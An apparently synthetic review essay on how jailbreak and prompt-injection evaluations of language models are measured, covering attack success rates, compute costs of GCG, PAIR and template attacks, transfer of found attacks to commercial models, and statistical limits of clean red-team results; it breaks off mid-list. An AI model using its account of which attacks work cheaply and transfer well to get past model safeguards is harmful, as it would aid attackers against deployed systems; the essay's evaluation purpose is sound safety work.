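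Maple and colleagues argue that attackers can try several configurations, so a defender who looks only at the best one may overlook requests that others would break. This is their reply to the objection that the average doesn't matter because attackers will use the best configuration, though they accept that the best rate is useful. They add that earlier papers rarely give enough information to calculate how many requests several configurations would break between them, because two configurations with 50% success might work on the same requests or on completely different ones.

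The average also has a weakness, since it depends on which versions of an attack the authors include. In the bijection test on Mistral, six of the 36 versions averaged a 66% success rate, and the other 30 averaged 6%. The VSM is 0.80 for all 36 but would be 0.19 for the six strong ones alone. Authors could therefore make an attack look more or less consistent by removing or adding weak versions.

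Under the paper's definition, those six strong versions leave all 26 letters unchanged, so the model receives the request in plain text along with some examples. The most successful version on each of the three models was one of these six. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that encoding the request helped, and it shows why a jailbreak study needs a plain request for comparison.

Union coverage also has the problem of unequal attempts. The best version's 81% comes from one attempt per request, while the 100% comes from 36. Some of the increase may come from the variety of the attacks and some from the extra attempts. Running the best version 36 times per request could separate the two effects, but Maple and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their figures do show that one attempt with the best version can miss many requests that the attack could break.

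Choosing the best configuration after seeing the results adds another bias. Suppose ten attack prompts each have a true success rate of 50%. If a tester tries each one on 50 requests, the highest measured rate will be about 60% on average. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the best prompt on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

Readers usually can't correct a poor comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often didn't define ASR clearly and that the published code often omitted the calculation. When researchers save every prompt, reply and judgment, others can apply a new judge or count only the first attempt. Without those records, they have to rerun the experiment, as Chouldechova and colleagues did.

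### Red teaming without a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues don't think all red teaming should produce measurements. Testers often use it to show that a failure is possible or to discover problems nobody had thought of. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal private data from its training has found a serious flaw, whether the method works on 2% or 90% of attempts.

To show that a model can be made to fail, testers need a clear definition of failure and someone to check that the reply meets it. They don't need a representative sample of requests, an equal number of attempts for each system or a judge with known error rates. But a confirmed failure doesn't show that this model is less safe than another, since the testers may have spent longer on it.

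## How should an attacker's effort be counted?

Testers who spend longer on one model than on another will usually find more failures in it, so a fair comparison must account for effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who asks two models for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

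Cryptographers have long judged a system by how much effort it takes to break, which they call its work factor, rather than by whether it can be broken at all. Anyone can break an ordinary cipher by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and uses the best known method.

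Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models in the same way. They argue that developers should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers, not for perfect robustness. But the effort a successful attack takes is only an upper limit on the work factor, because somebody may find an easier attack.

### Which attacker does each unit describe?

Effort can mean several things, and each unit suits a different attacker:

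| Unit | Attacker it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Someone whose account the provider may close after repeated refusals | Work done before each attempt |
| Tokens | A customer who pays for each token | Work done away from the service |
| Computation | Someone who runs an attack program on their own machines | Skill, and attacks that others have already found |
| Hours | A team with a deadline | How many people and machines work at once |
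| Money | A criminal who compares the cost with the likely gain | Changes in prices |
| Expertise | Someone who has plenty of time but little skill | It has no standard measure |

Attempts are the easiest to count, but they can differ greatly. Some attacks lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages, each sent as a separate request. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a whole invented conversation into a single request. Counting requests makes this attack seem to take less effort, even though the model may read just as much text.

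Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort as computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and a tester can convert it into energy or money for a given machine. Converting it into hours is harder because independent attempts can all run at the same time, while an attack that learns from each refusal has to take its steps in order.

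Computation also doesn't measure an attacker's skill. FAR.AI's experts assembled universal jailbreaks far more often than random selection did, but running either kind of attack would take a similar amount of computation.

### Success against computation

In the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues, an attack program gets up to ten steps for each harmful request. At each step it sends a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The program stops at the first success. The cost of running a model is approximately

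2 × *N* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* the number of tokens. The study compares three attacks:

- *The template attack* puts the request into one of eight ready-made framings, chosen at random. Each step costs one reply from the target and one judgment.
- *PAIR* also pays for the second language model that rewrites its prompts, which here has 7 billion parameters.
- *GCG* tries 128 changes to its string of tokens at each step. It also computes a gradient to find promising changes, which the study charges as three more runs. The target therefore has to process the prompt about 131 times per step.

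The researchers then plot the share of requests broken against the average computation used per request, which gives a risk-compute curve. Suppose an attacker has ten requests and each step takes 10 units of computation per request. Three requests break at the first step, so the success rate is 30% at an average of 10 units per request. The attacker runs a second step on the remaining seven, and two more break. This raises the success rate to 50% and the average computation to 17 units per request. In total, the attacker uses 170 units for five successes, or 34 units per success.

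The table shows the compute needed to reach 50% success on 200 harmful requests, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs). The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
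| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example conversations | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

Attacks with similar success rates can require different amounts of effort. All three attacks succeeded on every request against the untrained Tulu 3 model, but GCG used more than six times as much computation as the template attack to reach a 50% success rate. PAIR's success rates on the two Qwen2.5 models differ by two percentage points, but the larger model took two and a half times as much effort to attack.

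SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The training raised the compute needed for PAIR by 43% and for the template attack by 16%, but it made GCG much more effective. GCG never reached 50% success on the original model but reached it on SafeRL with 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because SafeRL trained on attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of tokens. They found the same pattern on a second set of 100 requests, some of which came from the first set.

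An attacker who can choose among these methods would not use GCG on either model. The template attack needs the least compute on both, so the extra training raised the lowest known compute for reaching 50% success from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. It also lowered the highest success rate that any of the three attacks reached in ten steps, from 98% to 83%. The improvement against GCG would matter more if an operator blocked the other two attacks.

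The averages also hide differences between subjects. The template attack on SafeRL took about five times as much effort to reach 50% success for harassment as for cybercrime. The extra effort needed to obtain abusive messages does not make it harder for an attacker to get help with hacking.

### How much of the cost comes from the target's size?

The larger Qwen2.5 model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. GCG took 20 times as much computation on the larger model, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against GCG but poorly against templates. But a larger model uses more computation per token, so attacking it can take more computation even if it is no harder to break.

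The table uses the study's formulas to show how large this effect is. It assumes a 100-token prompt for GCG, a 250-token reply and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000 tokens, all within the ranges the study reports.

| Cost of one step (TFLOPs) | Smallest model | Model 15 times as large | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG without the judge | 13.4 | 200 | 15-fold |
| GCG with the judge | 45 | 232 | 5-fold |
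| Template attack with the judge | 32.3 | 35.8 | 1.1-fold |

If GCG needed the same number of steps on both models, its compute would still rise 5-fold to 15-fold, depending on how much of the total came from the judge. Extra steps therefore explain only a factor of 1.3 to 4 of the 20-fold increase. For the template attack, they explain a factor of about 2.5. By this measure, the larger model may have resisted both attacks about equally well. The reported compute figures differ so much mainly because GCG runs the target 131 times per step, while the template attack uses most of its compute on the judge. GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was harder to break, but by much less than a factor of 20.

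The published totals also don't match the formulas. By the study's description, the judge uses about 32 TFLOPs per step, yet the reported total for the template attack on the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs. One GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take at least 168 TFLOPs, yet the reported total for the untrained Tulu 3 model is 59.3. Comparisons between models of the same size are safer than the absolute figures, provided the same error affects both.

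Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, divide the computation used in an attack by the computation that went into the target's original training, which removes most of the effect of model size. One of their two model families, Pythia, has ten sizes, all trained on about 300 billion tokens. A Pythia model with twice as many parameters takes about twice as much computation to train and to attack, so the ratio stays the same unless the model is harder to break.

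Measured this way, success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation. Larger models were often only slightly more resistant, and size alone did not reliably help. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam detection one model was easier to fool than one with a fiftieth as many parameters. The ratio is useful for comparing models, but an attacker's costs depend on the total computation used, however much the model cost to train.

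### Are these attacks expensive?

A work factor protects a system only if it makes attacks too expensive to carry out. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, and that the other attacks took half an hour to an hour. If the GPU rented for a dollar an hour, GCG would cost at most five cents per request and the template attack at most half a cent. Making either attack 20 times as expensive would deter very few people.

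The limit of ten steps also makes GCG look weaker than it is. Boreiko and colleagues allowed GCG 500 steps with 512 candidate changes each, or 256,000 candidates per request, compared with 1,280 in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues. "Not reached" therefore means that GCG did not reach 50% in a very short search.

An attacker can also avoid most of the effort by using an attack somebody else has already found. Boreiko and colleagues, who also measure effort in FLOPs, acknowledge that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack requiring no computation. Some of the attacks in their comparison start from prompts that people wrote earlier, and the count leaves out the work of writing them. They argue that developers will probably fix their models against published prompts, so such attacks do not last long.

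Attacks found on one model transfer to some models more than others. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found 40 successful attacks on an open model and sent them unchanged to commercial ones. The attacks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 15% to 17.5% of the time on two Claude models. The attacker did all the searching on a model that no provider was monitoring, and needed only one request to the commercial service for each attack.

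Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a version of this idea that takes less compute. They used GCG to find strings that worked on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then tried them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate on Qwen3-8B rose to 15% in the first few steps of the search, and further searching on the small model did not raise it.

The cost of finding an attack and the cost of reusing it should therefore be reported separately. If finding an attack costs *F* and each use costs *r*, an attacker who uses it *m* times pays

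*F*/*m* + *r*

per use. Suppose that an expert team spends 10,000 dollars on a universal jailbreak and each use costs one cent. The first use costs about 10,000 dollars. If a million people copy the jailbreak, the average cost is two cents. A high *F* can discourage a lone attacker with a single goal, but once the attack is public, *r* is the only cost that matters until the developer fixes the weakness.

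This also helps settle a disagreement about defences that only slow the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that making attacks take more effort could be as effective as lowering their success rate. Boreiko and colleagues compared two kinds of perplexity filter and found that one took four times as much search effort to attack, but the attack succeeded equally often against both. They call this difference a false sense of robustness. Requiring more effort does protect against attackers who have to run the search themselves and can't manage the extra work. But a fourfold increase rarely makes an attack infeasible, and it doesn't stop people who copy the result.

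### Why does success rise slowly?

Attackers who cannot find a better method can still make more attempts. If each attempt on a single request independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. But across many requests, researchers found that the share of requests on which every attempt had failed often fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law proportional to *k*^(−*b*) for some constant *b*.

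Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true:

1. After *k* attempts, the attacker has probably broken most of the requests with *p* well above 1/*k*, and few of those with *p* well below it.
2. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share of requests with *p* below 1/*k*.
3. If the share of requests with a chance below *p* is proportional to *p*^*b* when *p* is small, the share still unbroken is proportional to (1/*k*)^*b*, which is *k*^(−*b*).

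For example, if 10% of requests have a chance below one in 100 of breaking on each attempt, and 1% have a chance below one in 10,000, then *b* = 0.5. About 10% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and about 1% after 10,000. The attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the unbroken share tenfold, even though each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

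Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if very hard requests are distributed in this way. They also examined data from repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across requests followed a power law on every model except Llama 3 8B, where success rose faster. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

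The exponent *b* therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. Adding a few hundred easy requests raises the success rate at every budget, while adding very hard requests makes it level off sooner.

### Can a small test predict a large one?

If success follows a known curve, a tester can make a few attempts and calculate what many would achieve. The method developed by Feng and colleagues, which predicted success after 1,000 attempts from 100, can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a chosen success rate. They made 200 attempts per request and predicted the number needed to break 95% of requests:

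| Attack and target | Predicted attempts | Actual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the text, Llama 3.1 8B | 466 | 484 |
| Attack model trained to reason, Llama 3.1 8B | 382 | 320 |
| Attack model trained to reason, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

These errors are small enough for planning a test, and the result is easier to interpret than a success rate at an arbitrary budget. In one case, ten attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate after 50 attempts to within 0.3 percentage points.

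As attempts increase, an attack's success rate can level off at different points on different models. The attack program ADV-LLM broke 94% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B within 20 attempts, leaving little room to improve. On GPT-4.1-mini, it broke 67% within 200 attempts and only 75% within 1,000. An attack that made random changes to the text broke 93% of the same requests in 1,000 attempts, so when one attack's success rate levels off, the remaining requests may still be vulnerable to an attacker who switches methods.

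In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) challenges the power law itself. Biroli attacked several open models with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. The exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, so attacks were succeeding on the remaining requests faster than a fixed power law would predict.

Biroli's alternative gives each request a barrier that an attempt must get over. Each variation of the wording adds a random extra barrier, and the chance of success falls exponentially with the total height. Barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under the power law. Biroli fitted this model to results from up to 100 variations per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about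 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method.

Some researchers had reported that success eventually speeds up and becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once an attack has broken every request except the hardest, the curve reflects only that request, and success on a single request is always exponential. The change came later when the test included more requests, so it is weak evidence about how the model would respond to an attacker with a different goal.

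These curves also depend on the judge, so a curve can accurately predict what a judge will flag but still be a poor forecast of harm. People checked a sample of replies from one model and found that only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The predictions remained accurate with stricter labels, but attacks took much more effort, and up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

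Biroli tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. A smaller experiment with random character changes supported the same structure. All these methods assume that attempts are independent, so they do not describe PAIR or GCG, which use the result of one step to choose the next.

Developers also want to predict rare failures among millions of ordinary users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer and extrapolating from the queries most likely to do so. The method accounts for more queries than were tested but assumes they are the same kind as the test queries. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, whose past queries can serve as a sample, but less so for attackers, who deliberately change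 their queries when the old ones fail.

### What happens when attackers improve?

Many attack programs use one language model to write prompts for another, so a test's budget should account for the attacker's ability as well as the number of attempts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first retrained 22 open models to agree to write attacks. Each attacker then used four published methods, with up to 25 attempts on each of 50 harmful requests.

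Attackers' success rates rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. Targets with higher scores were usually harder to break. Success fell gradually as a target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then quickly once the target scored higher. Attackers' scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted their success better than their scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion.

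The exam score is only a rough substitute for what the researchers wanted to measure. Developers rarely publish how much safety training a model received, and more capable models may have received more. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. A developer can therefore make a model harder to break than its general ability suggests.

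Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red teamers will become less effective, because their abilities stay fixed while models improve. They represent a human by a single exam score of 89.8%, which does not capture knowledge of how to attack models. The experts in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests still assembled hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

A model already in use tends to become easier to attack, because its defences stay the same while new attackers become available. A result such as "5% success in 25 attempts" applies only to the attacking model used in the test, and a better one might succeed far more often with the same 25 attempts. Extrapolating the old curve to more attempts would not reveal this, because a better attacker changes the chance of success on every attempt.

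A fixed dollar budget also buys more attempts as prices fall. Suppose 30% of requests remain unbroken after an attacker has spent 100 dollars, and this share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts (*b* = 0.5). If the price of an attempt falls tenfold, the same 100 dollars leaves only about 9.5% unbroken, even though the model hasn't changed.

Evaluators can allow for this by stating which model wrote the attacks and when, and by repeating the test as stronger attackers appear. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed models regularly, and they want developers to measure how well a new model can attack other models before releasing it. Retesting helps most when the developer can still update the system, because a developer cannot strengthen copies of a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

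Defenders can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues compared the computation needed for attacks with the computation used for adversarial training, mostly for models that classify text. At every size they studied, doubling both amounts favoured the attacker. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. They suggest it might eventually reverse, but their largest models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters.

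## What does a test with no successful attack show?

Testers sometimes use up their whole budget without breaking the model. This result makes some failure rates implausible, and a short calculation can identify them, but it doesn't prove that the model has no weaknesses.

### The highest failure rate that fits the result

Suppose a tester draws 520 prompts at random from a large collection, sends each one to a model once, and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share *p* of the whole collection, the chance of this result is

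(1 − *p*)^520.

AdvBench is a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If a model's failure rate *p* is 0.1%, the chance of a clean run on this list is 59%, so a clean result is unsurprising. If *p* is 1%, the chance is only 0.5%. The chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.57%, or one in 174, so after a clean run the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%. Kaur gives this bound for AdvBench.

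If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above 3% at that confidence level, but not a rate of 2%.

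A bound of 0.57% still leaves plenty of room for a persistent attacker. If the true rate is just below it, 400 independent prompts from the same collection will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0057)^400 ≈ 90%.

A service that received a million such prompts a day could fail more than 5,000 times a day, and it would still be unsurprising for the test to find no successful attack.

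### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur also asks how much a null result should shift the beliefs of someone who is choosing between two possibilities: the model fails at rate *p*, or it fails at half that rate. Kaur picks half because safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two possibilities predict a clean result:

Λ = [ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2) ]^*n*.

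To update, multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by Λ. A value of 1 means that the test provided no evidence. For 520 prompts and someone who starts at 50%, the results are:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Λ | Belief in the higher rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a test with no failures is strong evidence against that rate. A model that fails 0.01% of the time would probably pass all 520 trials, so the same result barely helps distinguish it from a model that never fails.

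The conclusion then depends mostly on the starting belief. Someone who began 90% sure of the 0.1% rate would still be 87% sure after the clean test. The statistics article *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred, and that analysts should state it openly instead of retreating to a cautious upper bound.

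Kaur turns the formula around to find how many independent prompts a tester needs, all without a failure:

| What the clean result should achieve | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
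| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires cutting the odds a hundredfold. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every row at a rate of 1%, but only for the row that halves the odds at 0.1%.

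Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

The same formula gives a boundary. If nobody can run more than *N* independent trials, a clean result can cut the odds by a factor *F* only when the failure rate is above roughly

*p*_min = 2 ln(*F*) / *N*.

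With *N* = 100,000 and *F* = 2, the boundary is about one in 72,000. Below that rate, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds. Kaur argues that if a failure is that rare, developers should stop enlarging the test and look for another kind of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

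"No feasible benchmark" is a strong phrase for a limit that depends on these choices. Distinguishing *p* from a rate near zero, instead of from *p*/2, takes about half as many prompts. Testers can easily make 100,000 automated attempts, since Biroli made up to 10,000 on each of 400 requests. But those attempts were variations on the same 400 requests, and testers lack 100,000 *independent* prompts.

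Kaur also finds that in a test of 520 prompts, when the higher rate is 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. The figure of 1.4 therefore doesn't compare evidence for the model with evidence against it. Only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27% does a single failure both count against the model and carry less evidence than a clean result.

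Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and the paper favours skilled and independent red teaming, which security companies sell, over larger benchmarks. However, readers can check the calculations, and Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. The failure rates are assumptions, because published estimates for leading models are sparse. Kaur also says that the boundary would move if someone found an adaptive method whose required effort grows more slowly than 1/*p* as failures become rarer.

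### What counts as one trial?

All these formulas assume independent trials, but red teamers' prompts rarely are. An expert who sends 100 prompts, revising each one after reading the last refusal, is following a single line of attack. If the idea behind it is hopeless, all 100 will fail. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would start over with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

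The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as one trial. If the 100 prompts were independent trials, the tester could put the failure rate per prompt below 3%. Treating the whole campaign as one trial, the tester can conclude only that fewer than 95% of such campaigns would succeed.

Fixed lists have a milder form of the same problem, because their authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

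*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 520 prompts come from 26 templates with 20 versions each:

| Agreement *ρ* | Effective number of prompts | Approximate bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 179 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6% |
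| 1 | 26 | 11% |

Kaur warns that putting *n*_eff into the bound gives only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that represents the agreement directly. A test with no successful attack also provides no information about *ρ*, because every trial has the same outcome. The tester therefore has to estimate *ρ* from another language model that does fail on some of the prompts.

Agreement can be very high in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across the 30 models it evaluated, *ρ* averaged 0.896, so 40 questions gave about as much information as one independent question. The effective sample was about 130, and the proper margin of error was 7.5 percentage points, rather than the 1.2 points that result from treating every question as independent.

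A tester also has to say whether a trial counts as one prompt or one reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. They first generated one reply per request by always taking the most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 replies per request at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | At least one in 10,000 replies |
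|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored the replies, and with so many replies per request, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if the model refused every time. The judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its false positive rate there must have been lower, but the exact figures for the other models are uncertain. Still, one refusal is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request every time.

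### A model that the test ought to break

A test can also find no successful attack because the test itself doesn't work. The attack program may have a bug, the attacks may be out of date, or the judge may miss successes. Testers can check for these faults with a positive control, which means running the same procedure, including the judge, on a model already known to be breakable. If the test finds no successful attack on that model either, the original result is not evidence of robustness.

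Kaur uses the control to calculate how much a failed campaign is worth. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one, whose remaining weaknesses the operator can tolerate. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

In Kaur's illustrative figures, an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model with probability *q*₁ = 0.9 and against an acceptable one with probability *q*₀ = 0.1. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need a clean run of about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. If *q*₀ were 0.85, the failed campaign would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5, because the campaign almost always succeeds against either kind of model and its failure was probably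 bad luck. For a failed campaign to be strong evidence of safety, the campaign must therefore usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against acceptable ones.

Running the procedure on the control gives an estimate of *q*₁, but one run is not enough. If a team breaks the control in nine out of ten campaigns, its best estimate of *q*₁ is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is about 61%. If *q*₁ is 61% and *q*₀ is still 0.1, a failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 2.3. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because the tester first needs a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable controls but almost never publish the success rates.

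The control must also be about as hard to break as the target. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG, an attack that searches for gibberish that breaks the model, succeeded on every request against a version of Tulu 3 without safety training. A tester who used that version as a control would have concluded that the attack worked. But against Qwen3-4B, GCG failed on 64% of requests within ten steps, while PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompts after each refusal, succeeded on 98%. So PAIR broke the model on nearly all the requests where GCG failed.

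An untrained model can show that the software runs and that the judge recognises an obvious failure. To show that the search is strong enough, the tester needs a control with a known weakness and safety training similar to the target's. A developer could make one by training a weakness into a copy of the target without telling the red team what the weakness is. Even this control may mislead if the real target behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kaur points out that *q*₁ would then overstate the campaign's power against the target.

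### Attackers do not send average prompts

Even with independent trials and a good control, the 0.57% bound would describe an average over the prompts in the collection, but an attacker looks for the worst prompt. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that an attacker can use any attack and needs only one to succeed.

A model's average performance can be much better than its worst-case performance. It could fail on every prompt of some unusual kind and still pass the test if the collection contains almost none of them. The test data don't limit how often attackers will send such prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large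 public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how well the benchmarks represent them.

Even harmless-looking rewording can make a harmful reply much more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to design attacks. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A tester who used only the original wording would probably never have seen a failure.

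Public competitions show the gap on a larger scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke every model, although not in every scenario. A sample of 520 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 would have had about a 7% chance of containing no successes. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker who knew one could do much better than the average participant.

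The gap was even wider in an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). About 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but participants got all 22 models to show every target behaviour.

The result also depends heavily on which attacks the tester chooses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a family of attacks that disguise requests in fixed ways, without learning from the replies. On Fable 5, 17 of roughly 50,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.04%. Two other families together succeeded 2.72% of the time on the same model. If attempts were independent, a tester who made 520 attempts with the fixed disguises would have had an 81% chance of seeing no successes, compared with less than one in a million for the same number of attempts with the other two families.

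### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Developers can also make a fixed test less informative by improving their model against it, because they can block the attacks they know it contains, deliberately or not, while leaving similar ones open. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most at success rates above 90%, although most of the original reports gave rates near zero.

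A clean score on a fixed set of attacks shows that the defence stops those attacks, but not how it would do against someone who studies it. A poor score is more informative, because an attack that works reveals a weakness however old the attack is. Fixed sets are therefore useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened a known weakness.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in defences against prompt injection. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The team ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, which may explain part of the difference.

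A defence may be breakable even if its designers tried adaptive attacks and none succeeded. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the designers had attempted such tests. No single attack strategy would have broken all 13, so a designer who adapts only one attack can easily miss the one that works.

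### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 is more worrying than one it refuses a billion times in a row, even though trying either one once will usually produce a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues) uses these differences to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

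They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. The forecast has four steps:

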